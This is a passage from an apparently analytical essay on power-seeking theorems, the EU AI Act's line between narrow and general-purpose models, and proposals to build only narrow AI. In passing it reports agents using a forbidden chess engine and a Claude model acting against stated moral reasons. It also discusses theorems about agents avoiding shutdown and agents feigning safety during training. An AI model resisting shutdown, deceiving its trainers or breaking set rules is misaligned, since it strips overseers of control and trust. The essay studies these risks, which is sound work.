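A general agent can consider many more outcomes than a narrow one, including some that have nothing to do with its assigned task, as the agents that used a forbidden chess engine did. If switching it off leads to one outcome and leaving it on leads to a million, the ratio could be a million to one, provided the agent is skilled enough to find and reach those outcomes. Generality matters to the theorem mainly because it can enlarge the set of outcomes, while the definition of retargetability covers both narrow and general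 systems.

A system with little power in this sense can still be dangerous. The drug-design program produced a list of possible toxins after a change of goal alone, with no new options.

### Counting goals and predicting them

A real chess program also shows why the count is a poor guide to what a particular system will do. The program gives checkmate as soon as it can, although this ends the game and leaves it with no further choices. Its designers deliberately chose a goal that makes ending the game worthwhile, even though such goals may be a small minority of all possible goals.

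The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that theorems of this kind assume almost nothing about the people who build the agents. A proof that many bad goals exist for every good one shows at most that designers should use some judgement. Choosing a good goal may be difficult, but Thorstad says that this needs a separate argument.

Some evidence supports such an argument, including the boat-racing program whose score led it to drive in circles. However, its designers' mistake was not random either, because they chose a score related to what they wanted. A random permutation would usually have produced a goal unrelated to racing. Evidence that designers make mistakes therefore does not justify treating every permutation as equally likely.

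Turner also came to have reservations. A footnote in the 2022 paper warns that training an agent with a reward does not necessarily make it pursue that reward. The reward changes the network during training, but the network may behave differently in a new situation. Turner later said he had been wrong to defend the study of optimal policies, which maximise a reward perfectly, though he still thought the theorems were informative about agents that plan using their own goals.

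His memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* criticises prominent counting arguments for deceptive alignment, the idea that training will produce a system that behaves well only until it can pursue a different goal. The 2022 theorem has a different conclusion, but it also counts possibilities, so using it to predict what a trained agent will do requires a further premise about which goals training is likely to produce.

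### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to supply this premise. They consider only goals for which the agent's behavior in training was the best possible. This usually leaves more than one goal. In the video game *CoinRun*, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behavior fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

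Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent that reaches a new situation and can either shut down or continue. They assume that training included none of the situations it could reach from there. Swapping the values that a goal assigns to these situations therefore cannot make the goal conflict with training, so all the swaps the theorem needs are allowed. If continuing gives the agent access to n suitable situations that it can visit repeatedly, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals consistent with training favour continuing, or at least 90% when n is nine.

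An agent that values the future more has more suitable situations, because it receives the reward for shutting down only once but can receive the reward for another situation many times. Suppose it values a reward 10% less for each step it has to wait. A situation it can stay in from the next step onwards then counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times as much as a single visit. If the agent first gets there on the 22nd step, the total is still about 1.09, just enough to make the swap work.

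This reply only partly answers the objection. Krakovna and Kramar allow training to rule out goals, but they assume that it is equally likely to select any of the remaining ones. Real training might strongly favour some of them. They list this among six simplifying assumptions, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all and that no reward is negative. Excluding negative rewards makes continuing more attractive, because the agent never has a negative reward to avoid by shutting down.

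The assumption that everything after the choice is new also limits the result. If developers had included shutdown in training, swapping its value could produce a goal that no longer fitted the agent's behavior, and the proof would fail. Thorstad complains that some threats in power-seeking theorems have simple technical fixes, and training agents to accept shutdown might be one such fix.

Such a fix works only if the agent treats a real shutdown like the ones in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that it would. If a capable agent with the wrong goal tried to look safe during training, as MIRI feared, it would earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the wrong goal along with the good behavior. The theorem does not establish this prediction about future systems.

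### From keeping options open to taking control

An agent can keep its options open, or even avoid being switched off, without coming close to ruling the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help many agents achieve their goals from the claim that they will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He would find money useful, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

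The theorem allows for an agent with such values, because a ranking that gives a low value to any outcome involving bank robbery is one of the many it counts. So the dispute is again about which rankings are likely.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), finds that even randomly selected desires would favour choices that leave less to chance and preserve the agent's current desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving options, and that few other tendencies follow without stronger assumptions about the designers. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes even the tendency to preserve goals, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require it. These results fall far short of showing that an agent that prefers flexibility would plan to take control.

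Misaligned goals could fill the gap in the argument, but Thorstad replies that they would have to be extremely bad. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To support the strongest claim, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it would accept disempowerment to get it. He accepts that simple agents learn the wrong goals. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it collected keys and ignored the chests. But he expects broad training to make such errors less likely, because a language model can explain why collecting keys is a mistake.

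Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused, saying that its goal was to save lives and that this would cause needless harm. The answer is evidence that the model understood the moral objection, but weaker evidence about what it would do, because a model can recognise a reason against an action and still take it. Claude Opus 5 did so with its colleague's protein designs, though that was a minor offence compared with disempowering humanity.

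*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but argues that it often predicts little, because in many situations none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others. A medical degree and a pilot's licence, for example, each open careers that the other does not, so knowing that someone wants more options does not tell us which they will choose. Instrumental convergence is more likely to predict behavior when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A general agent might have that chance, whereas a chess program that can only name moves never will.

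## The European Union's legal line between narrow and general models

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places special duties on anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The provider must document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of narrow models have none of these duties, though a product that contains a narrow model may fall under other parts of the Act.

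Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of products by other companies. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. Legislators did not define "significant generality" or explain how to tell whether two tasks are distinct, so the definition has the same gap as Yampolskiy's criterion, which does not define a domain.

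### Four tests from 2023

Uuk and colleagues tried to fill this gap while the EU was still negotiating the law. One draft definition was so broad that it might have covered linear regression, a simple way of fitting a line to data. In a survey of European start-ups, 45% thought their systems were general-purpose under the draft, and another 13% weren't sure. Uuk and colleagues compared four possible tests.

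One test would class a system as general if it could do more than a certain number of tasks, such as ten, from a list drawn up by officials. The result depends heavily on the list. O*NET, a database of occupations, has 19,500 task statements, with separate entries for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them, but it also has a shorter list of about 300 activities. If every Atari game counted as a task, a program that could play only Atari games would easily be classed as general. Officials would also have to keep the list up to date, and a developer could avoid the law by keeping a system just below the limit.

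Another test measures how well the system performs its tasks, so it excludes programs that can attempt almost anything but do it badly. Developers already compare their systems on standard tests, so officials would have plenty of data. But somebody would have to choose the pass mark, and a developer could make its system look weaker than it is.

The adaptability test measures how easily people can redirect a system to a new task by instructing it, showing it a few examples or fine-tuning it. The fantasy game AI Dungeon passes this test. Like Yampolskiy's criterion, the test needs a limit on how much fine-tuning is allowed.

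The emergence test looks for abilities that appear as a model gets larger, such as GPT-3's ability to add. By 2022 researchers had listed more than 100 examples in language models. But developers cannot always predict which abilities will appear, and a system may be general even if nobody has observed emergent abilities in it. Uuk and colleagues therefore considered emergence good evidence that a system is general, but its absence poor evidence that it is narrow. They suggested that passing any one of the four tests should be enough to classify a system as general-purpose, although the tests work best together.

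The final definition depends mostly on how many tasks a model can perform ("a wide range") and how well it performs them ("competently"). Adaptability matters only slightly, through the requirement that other companies can build the model into their products. A model that had few skills but could learn any new task from one demonstration might therefore fall outside the definition, even though it would be exceptionally easy to redirect.

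### The Commission's compute threshold

The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, decided it could not list every task and capability that makes a model general, and it wanted a condition that companies could easily check. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally classify a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

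A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. The threshold applies to the total number of steps in training, not the speed of the computer. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about three years to reach 10^23, and 1,000 such chips would take about 28 hours.

This total reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data. For many models, a common rule of thumb is:

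C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens processed in training. A model with one billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission chose the threshold with models of about this size in mind. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, suggests treating a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision. In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model predicts the next word of a text.

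The Commission requires that a model be able to generate language because, in its view, language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output supports such a wide range of abilities. People also use language to redirect most general models to new tasks, so the models that meet the requirement are roughly those that can take instructions, although a model can produce language without being able to follow an instruction.

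Even so, the criterion is only a starting point. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks well, and a model that fails it may still be general-purpose if it shows significant generality and can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission expects both exceptions to be rare. Its examples include the following:

| What the developer trained the model to do | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose AI model? |
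|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a broad range of text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Handle text, but without a wide range of skills | 10^22 FLOP | No | No |
| Transcribe speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it does little else well |
| Generate music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it does little else well |
| Play chess or video games | 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Model the weather or physical systems | 10^24 FLOP | No | No |

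The chess and weather examples show that an enormous amount of training does not make a model general under the guidelines, and the transcription example shows that producing language doesn't either. But to use the exceptions, a company has to decide what counts as a narrow set of tasks, the question the criterion was supposed to help it avoid. The criterion is most useful for ordinary language models, whose generality few people would dispute.

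### Modified models

Many companies adapt models built by others, so the law also needs a rule for when an adapted model counts as new. The European Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run starts as work on the same model. Under this approach, AlphaZero's chess and Go networks would be separate models because each began with random weights, while a language model remains the same model however often its developer fine-tunes it.

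A company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original developer used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the second company would have to use more than 10^24 FLOP. A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for most general-purpose models. A company that becomes a provider in this way has to document only its modification.

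The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level. The makers of AI Dungeon would almost certainly have stayed below it when they fine-tuned GPT-3. The rule saves small companies a lot of paperwork, but compute is only a rough guide to how much a modification changes a model. A small amount of training in one dangerous skill could matter more than a large amount of training to improve the model's grammar.

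Some changes involve no training. A different harness, for example, greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. It is unclear whether such a change modifies the model or only the system around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers, laws and technical standards, and found that lawmakers have left the definitions unclear. The paper proposes that a model should mean the trained parameters and the architecture, and that a system should also include other components, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs. By these definitions, a company that writes a harness changes only the system. It could greatly increase what people can do with a model without becoming the model's provider, although it may have duties as the provider of a system.

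Courts may also need to make this distinction. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model's developer because components they had added to the system elicited the behavior.

### Systemic risk

The Act imposes further duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other attacks. A general-purpose model is in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which would take about four months on the 1,000 chips in the earlier example.

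A provider that expects to cross this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, but it cannot avoid the category by citing its safety measures. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Since the standard is relative to the most advanced models, the required level of capability will rise over time. In principle, a model could leave the category because newer models had overtaken it, even though it was as dangerous as before.

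For narrow systems, the definition of systemic risk matters more than the numerical threshold. Legislators defined it as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, so a narrow model cannot pose systemic risk in the legal sense, however much harm it could do. This excludes the drug-design program that proposed thousands of possible toxins, and any more powerful successor that does only the same kind of work. Other laws may still apply to what people do with such programs.

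### ESM3, a general model of proteins

A model that does many tasks within one science is harder to classify. ESM3, the protein model that Qureshi and colleagues examined, works with a protein's amino acid sequence, the three-dimensional shape it folds into, and its function in an organism. A user supplies some of this information, and the model fills in the rest.

This arrangement lets ESM3 perform several tasks. It can predict a protein's shape from its sequence, propose a sequence that would fold into a given shape, and design a new protein from keywords describing the desired function. Switching between these tasks takes little or no further training. ESM3 is general by Yampolskiy's criterion if each task is a separate domain, but narrow if they all belong to the single domain of protein science.

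The Act can be read as either including or excluding ESM3 as a general-purpose model. ESM3 meets the requirement about building the model into other products, because other software can easily use its output. Its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, more than the billion mentioned in the recital. But the next recital gives models that produce text, audio, images or video as typical examples of general-purpose models, which suggests that legislators meant something broader. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the text leaves unclear whether generality within a single field is enough.

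The guidelines make it much harder to classify ESM3 as a general-purpose model, because it does not generate human language. They also list models of "physical systems" as out-of-scope examples, and Qureshi and colleagues think this description closely fits ESM3. They conclude that the Act does not appear to regulate the model in any meaningful way. In particular, its provider does not seem to have the duty to reduce systemic risks, because only providers of general-purpose models can have that duty.

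This result fits poorly with other parts of the Act. Another recital names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the danger that AI will make weapons easier to develop. The list of factors that the Commission considers when it designates a model mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. Legislators evidently had biology in mind, but these provisions apply only to models that meet a requirement that biological models may be unable to meet. Experts dispute how much such models add to the risk of an attack, but that risk depends little on whether a model can write English.

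One of Qureshi and colleagues' figures is probably wrong. They report that the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 771 billion tokens, which would put it well above the general-purpose threshold. According to the rule of thumb, a model of that size would use only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP to process those tokens once, so it would have needed about 165 passes through the data to reach the reported figure. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would have needed only two or three, so the figure almost certainly belongs to that version.

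The correction matters because anyone can download the smallest version of ESM3, while users can reach the larger ones only through the company's own service, which filters requests for safety. Qureshi and colleagues focused on the smallest version for this reason. They thought it met the compute half of the criterion and failed only on language, but it probably fails both. This strengthens their conclusion that the criterion excludes it but weakens one of their remedies. If the Commission dropped only the language requirement, the criterion would cover the largest version but still miss the smallest, which is the easiest to misuse.

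The exception for models that fail the criterion but show significant generality could still apply to any version of ESM3, though Qureshi and colleagues don't discuss it. In its physical-systems example, the Commission excludes a model only if it can do just a narrow set of tasks, so it could decide that predicting shapes, designing sequences and identifying functions are distinct enough to make ESM3 general. It could then designate the model as having systemic risk if it also found the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Qureshi and colleagues favour this combination of classification and designation, along with a revision of the guidelines, as the easiest short-term remedy.

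They also suggest changing the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model without first finding that it is general. This would take longer but deal with the problem more directly, because officials would no longer have to stretch the meaning of "general" to regulate a model whose danger comes from its abilities in one field. Another suggestion is to add biological models to the EU's export controls, which would help with buyers abroad but not with misuse inside the EU.

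### Regulating models or regulating their uses

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, advise governments to base most rules on how people use AI and what happens as a result. They think general models make poor targets for regulation because the same model has uses that raise different problems, such as discrimination in screening job applicants, confidentiality in drafting legal documents and unsuitable material in writing children's stories. A rule for the model itself has to ignore these differences, so it ends up relying on features such as size and training compute. Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

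General models are also harder to test than narrow ones. An inspector can check a narrow system that predicts loan repayment against cases with known outcomes. A general model has no single task to test, and its behavior may change when another company adapts it. The evidence on cheating is consistent with this, since a model's behavior at chess was a poor guide to its behavior in office work.

Thresholds based on technical features can also include harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues give the examples of climate models, which may need a lot of computing, and misinformation bots, which may need very little. The EU's language requirement excludes harmless weather models, but it also excludes ESM3.

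Companies may also change their technology to escape a rule without reducing the danger. The EU's law on genetically modified crops covered those altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers responded by using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, which may be just as risky. An AI developer could similarly try to keep its training compute just below a legal limit.

Wang and colleagues would still allow technical thresholds if rules about use were impractical, if the danger was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. They think catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, may meet these conditions, because punishment after a catastrophe would come too late. Their advice is therefore less opposed to the EU's extra duties for the most advanced models than it first appears.

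Their argument for this exception has a weakness, however, because they describe catastrophic harm as a danger of general-purpose AI but not of task-specific AI. The false nuclear warning of 1983 is strong evidence against that, and a protein model that helped someone design a pathogen would be another counterexample. The reasons for acting before a catastrophe apply equally to a narrow system that could cause one.

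Rules about use would apply to ESM3 differently. Wang and colleagues recommend looking at every step between a harmful idea and the harm itself. To make a pathogen, an attacker would need materials, equipment and somewhere to work, so a government could require suppliers to screen orders and researchers to obtain licences. These rules would apply whether the attacker used a protein model, a language model or no AI. They would still work after a model's weights became public, when restricting access to the model would achieve very little.

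But suppliers can stop only people who need to order from them, and they may not recognise a new design as dangerous. Restricting access to the model before release does not depend on suppliers catching every order, so the two kinds of rule can support each other. Neither requires officials to decide whether the model is general, as long as they can judge what it would help someone do.

### Definitions in other countries

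Few other governments have written the distinction into law as explicitly as the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with 19 places that do not host a leading AI developer, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The survey covers rules and policy documents published by 30 July 2026 and excludes the United States and China.

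Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one definition of general-purpose AI or a related term, for a total of 52. Just over two-thirds of these definitions did not mention the ability to perform various tasks. Many instead defined "generative AI" by listing the kinds of content it produces. A generative model is not always general-purpose. For example, the EU's guidelines class a model that only writes music as narrow.

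Most governments also use a written description to decide which models are covered. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability test and let officials designate particular models. Companies elsewhere therefore have fewer numbers to calculate, but more room for argument about whether a description fits.

Only 5 of the 20 binding instruments in the survey defined general-purpose AI or something similar, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones, even though definitions would have had the most effect in binding instruments. One reason may be that many laws do not need the category. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions were nearly four times more likely to concern what someone does with a system than what the system can do. This focus on use is much closer to what Wang and colleagues recommend.

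The EU was the only jurisdiction whose definitions covered all six features that Schwab and colleagues looked for, including large scale, a variety of tasks and use as a basis for other systems. This is partly because, as they acknowledge, they used the EU's Act to help draw up their list. The result is therefore better evidence that other governments have not copied the EU's definition than that the EU's definition is the best.

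### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). These powers include fines (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

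The Commission's Code of Practice is a voluntary document with detailed measures for meeting the duties. During the first year, the Commission did not treat companies that had signed the code as having broken their commitments if they hadn't yet carried out every measure. That period has ended. Schwab and colleagues note that a recent amendment to the Act removed the Commission's power to extend such a code to companies that have not signed it. Those companies must still meet the duties in the Act, but they can propose other ways of doing so.

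A company that wrongly treats its model as narrow now risks a fine. The guidelines indicate how the Commission will probably classify the model, but they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret "significant generality", including whether a model limited to proteins can have it.

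## Proposals to build only narrow systems

If general systems are more dangerous than narrow ones, one response is to build only narrow ones. Yampolskiy took this position in the 2013 discussion that produced his criterion, saying that domain experts could deliver most of the conceivable benefits of AI without AGI. He had already proposed review boards like those that approve medical research. A panel of AI experts would read each research proposal and decide whether it concerned a limited-domain system or might lead to AGI.

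One participant in the discussion found it hard to imagine AGI within five years, and thought that the boards might therefore have nothing to do and that some country might later abandon the rules. The participant also pointed out that Yampolskiy had told an interviewer that relinquishment, or giving up the technology, was conceivable but not desirable, even though his review boards seemed to amount to relinquishment.

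Yampolskiy replied that even if nobody could imagine a workable design now, someone might propose one in four years, and that by the time it looked obvious it would be too late. He worried less about small countries because he thought only superpowers develop cutting-edge technology. He now said that giving up or delaying AGI was desirable, but that he did not think anyone could do so in practice, even though he recommended the boards.

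A board would also have trouble recognising potentially general research in advance. In 2017, four years after the discussion, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a paper mainly about machine translation. A board that went by the stated application would probably have approved it as limited-domain work. To catch it, the board would have had to ask what else the method could learn, and asking that would have delayed a lot of ordinary research.

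### Three later proposals

Three later proposals draw the line elsewhere. The engineer Eric Drexler made the earliest in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The physicist Anthony Aguirre made another in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The third is a draft treaty by four members of MIRI's governance team, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than people at essentially all intellectual work.

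| Proposal | What it permits | Where it draws the line | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Limited-domain research | Whether a project might lead to AGI | Boards of AI experts |
| Drexler | Services of any skill, including services that develop other services | Bounded tasks | No special inspector |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Narrow systems, and general ones that people can control | High autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, plus limits on computing | Courts, regulators and chip makers |
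| Scher and colleagues | Existing models, smaller new ones and safe specialised applications | 10^24 FLOP of training, plus research towards superintelligence | An international technical body, and the US and China separately |

### Drexler's many services

In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler called his idea "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He forecast that companies would automate AI research one task at a time, which would let them produce new AI services faster and faster. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in a bounded time. A superhuman translation program would qualify, even though it would need to know a great deal about history, engineering and science, because the definition limits the system's task rather than its knowledge.

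Suppose a company wants to forecast crop diseases and no service does this yet. It could ask a development service to build and test one. The new service might be narrow, but the collection of services would have moved into a new domain without anyone redesigning it. The collection is general by Yampolskiy's criterion, much as AlphaZero's learning method was general although its trained networks were not. Drexler wants to do without a single agent that has all these skills and pursues broad goals of its own.

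Drexler did not claim that this arrangement would be safe in itself. He warned in his report that services could empower people with bad intentions and make it easier for someone to build a dangerous AGI agent. His proposal contains no rule to stop that person. Four years later, he thought his model still fitted AI development quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected.

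### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre considers AI systems most dangerous when they combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow. A capable chatbot that only answers questions is general but has little autonomy, and a modest personal assistant might be general and autonomous but not very intelligent. Because each lacks one of the three properties, its maker would face ordinary liability under his proposal, and a victim would have to show that the maker was at fault. The maker of a system with all three would be liable for any harm it caused, regardless of fault, and individuals could in some cases face criminal charges.

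Aguirre also calls for hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. Governments could enforce them through the hardware, because only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, and a chip can be built to stop working unless its owner keeps renewing a licence. Aguirre admits that such limits are imprecise, since computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. He relies on them mainly to prevent superintelligence, and on liability and regulation to deal with systems closer to human level.

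He wants people to build "Tool AI" instead, which need not be narrow. It can combine general models with narrow ones as long as people keep guaranteed control.

Autonomy is a difficult basis for a law because other people can add it to a model later. A harness can turn a chatbot into an agent without changing its weights. The maker of a passive general model could guarantee that it stays passive only by controlling how everyone else runs it, which is impossible once the weights are public.

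Systems are also hard to classify by generality. The essay's table of definitions lists chess programs as an example of narrow AI and MuZero as an example of general-purpose AI, but the network that MuZero's developers trained for chess is a chess program.

The drug-design program that proposed toxins lacked both generality and autonomy, so its makers would easily have qualified for the lighter rules. Aguirre expects ordinary regulation to manage the dangers of such systems, as it does with other dangerous products. Whether ordinary regulation can do this depends on the product, and a government that wanted to prevent the misuse of biological models would need other rules.

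### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so Scher and colleagues limit training compute instead. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller runs. Further training of an existing model could use up to 10^23 FLOP. These limits are strict by current standards, since training the downloadable models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b took four to five times the maximum compute. People could still use models like these, so the treaty would keep general AI near its present level without abolishing it.

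The compute limits apply regardless of a model's purpose, so large specialised systems need exceptions. Scher and colleagues promise explicit exceptions for safe, application-specific work such as driverless cars. They also want to restrict research as little as possible, preventing more capable general models but not useful narrow ones. They accept that their definition of AI may be too broad and say that it should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition.

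Under the treaty's limits, developers probably could not train a protein model like the largest version of ESM3 without an exception, but a model like the smallest version, which anyone can download, might not even be monitored. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, and ESM3 is an unlikely route to that, but the treaty would do little to help a government worried about biological weapons.

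To make the limits enforceable, the treaty would move every large group of AI chips into monitored facilities. A group could stay outside if it had no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together, 16 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so at full speed they would take two years to reach the banned level. However, they would take only a week to reach 10^22 operations, so a developer could hide a run that required approval.

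Compute limits also weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. A single invention can speed this up. According to the same research, the transformer produced a 7.2-fold saving, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

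For this reason the treaty would restrict research as well as training. Inspectors would allow monitored runs to use only methods on an approved list, and governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This resembles Yampolskiy's review boards, but governments would enforce the rules. Because the list covers methods, a new network design would need approval even if its inventors intended it only for translation. This would delay some useful narrow systems. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and they suggest reaching it in stages.

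### The objection from incentives

In 2026, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues recommended specialised systems that learn quickly, basing their case on performance. If specialised systems were always better at their jobs, companies would build them voluntarily, without a treaty or inspectors.

The main objection to these proposals is that the market often rewards the opposite. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system that acts will tend to beat one that only advises, partly because it doesn't have to wait for a person. A program that only recommends trades loses money when a competitor's program trades before the owner has read the recommendation. A system that can act may also learn better, since it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and which tools to use. AlphaZero generated its own training games, and o3 wrote programs to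 test its answers.

Branwen's argument concerns autonomy, which a company could get from a narrow agent such as a driverless car. But companies have other reasons to build general systems. Aguirre acknowledges that a company with a general system can try every industry at once instead of choosing one. Its customers also avoid buying a separate product for each task. And a specialised system may soon be overtaken by a general one, as OpenAI's system for programming contests was by the company's next general model.

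Drexler replies that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" because people want tasks done, and a collection of services can do the same tasks. He also sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to machines, and he thinks people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest steps, so oversight need not slow it down. His argument is persuasive for work such as designing a bridge, where the client wants a design and benefits from checking it. It is less persuasive for an owner who wants a machine to earn money in any way it can, with as little supervision as possible, because that owner wants the open-ended agent itself. Companies have since put enormous effort into general agents, which counts against this part of his forecast.

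Another reply is that narrow tools would still earn a lot, even if they might earn less than general systems. *Keep the Future Human* expects Tool AI to remain an enormous industry even with limits on computing. Strict liability could then make narrow tools the more profitable product. Suppose a company expects an extra $10 billion from a general agent that has a 5% chance of causing $400 billion in damage. If the company has to pay for the damage, its expected loss is $20 billion, so building the agent is unprofitable. But if the company is worth only $100 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss falls to $5 billion and building the agent becomes profitable. Liability is therefore a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed what the company is worth, which is a good reason for the essay's additional measures, including criminal liability and court orders to stop dangerous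 work.

Scher and colleagues accept almost all of the objection. They describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each keeps going because the others would. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A treaty that bound everyone would remove that reason to race, but it would increase the reward for cheating, which is why so much of the draft concerns inspection. A narrow-only policy is therefore still possible, but a voluntary one is unlikely to last, and Yampolskiy's doubt about implementation remains unresolved.

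### Training on a narrow task alone

The pressure to build general systems would be weaker if engineers could make narrow ones just as good. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, then at MIT, observe that today's best systems for mathematics and programming also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking. Companies that want a specialised model usually fine-tune a general one, and the researchers ask whether this is necessary or just convenient.

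They studied it with an artificial task based on parity, which is whether the number of ones in a set of binary digits is odd or even. Each example contained 64 digits and four switches. Each switch stood for a fixed set of four positions among the 64, which the network had to discover. The answer was the parity of a switch's four digits when only that switch was on, and the parity of all 16 digits when all four were on.

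A network that has learned the simple versions can easily solve the hard one. Suppose the four sets contain 3, 2, 1 and 1 ones. Their parities are odd, even, odd and odd. Because three of them are odd, the total, 7, is odd too. A network that has not learned the sets has no partial answers to use. Changing any one of the 16 digits reverses the answer, so knowing only 15 of them doesn't help. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four.

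Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple tasks and the hard one, and 27 of them learned the hard task within two billion examples. Most of those 27 needed at most a tenth of that number. They then trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, with the same or a higher limit on examples of it, and none learned it. In this experiment, even a developer who wanted only the hard task would have needed to train on the simple ones too.

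The researchers stress that this task is fairly contrived, and nobody knows how many real tasks resemble it. Driverless cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text, and AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing only chess. But if writing good software depends on many simpler skills, including understanding what a customer means, training on code alone could fail in the same way. A review board that allowed only limited-domain research might then prevent some of the narrow systems it was supposed to encourage. The draft treaty has less of this problem because developers could still start from existing general models.

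### Cutting down a general model

Another method, called pruning, is to train a broad network and then remove what the narrow job doesn't need. Engineers measure how much worse the network does at the wanted task without each part, and delete the parts that matter least. Pruning isn't simple, because different skills can share neurons, the small units that make up a network.

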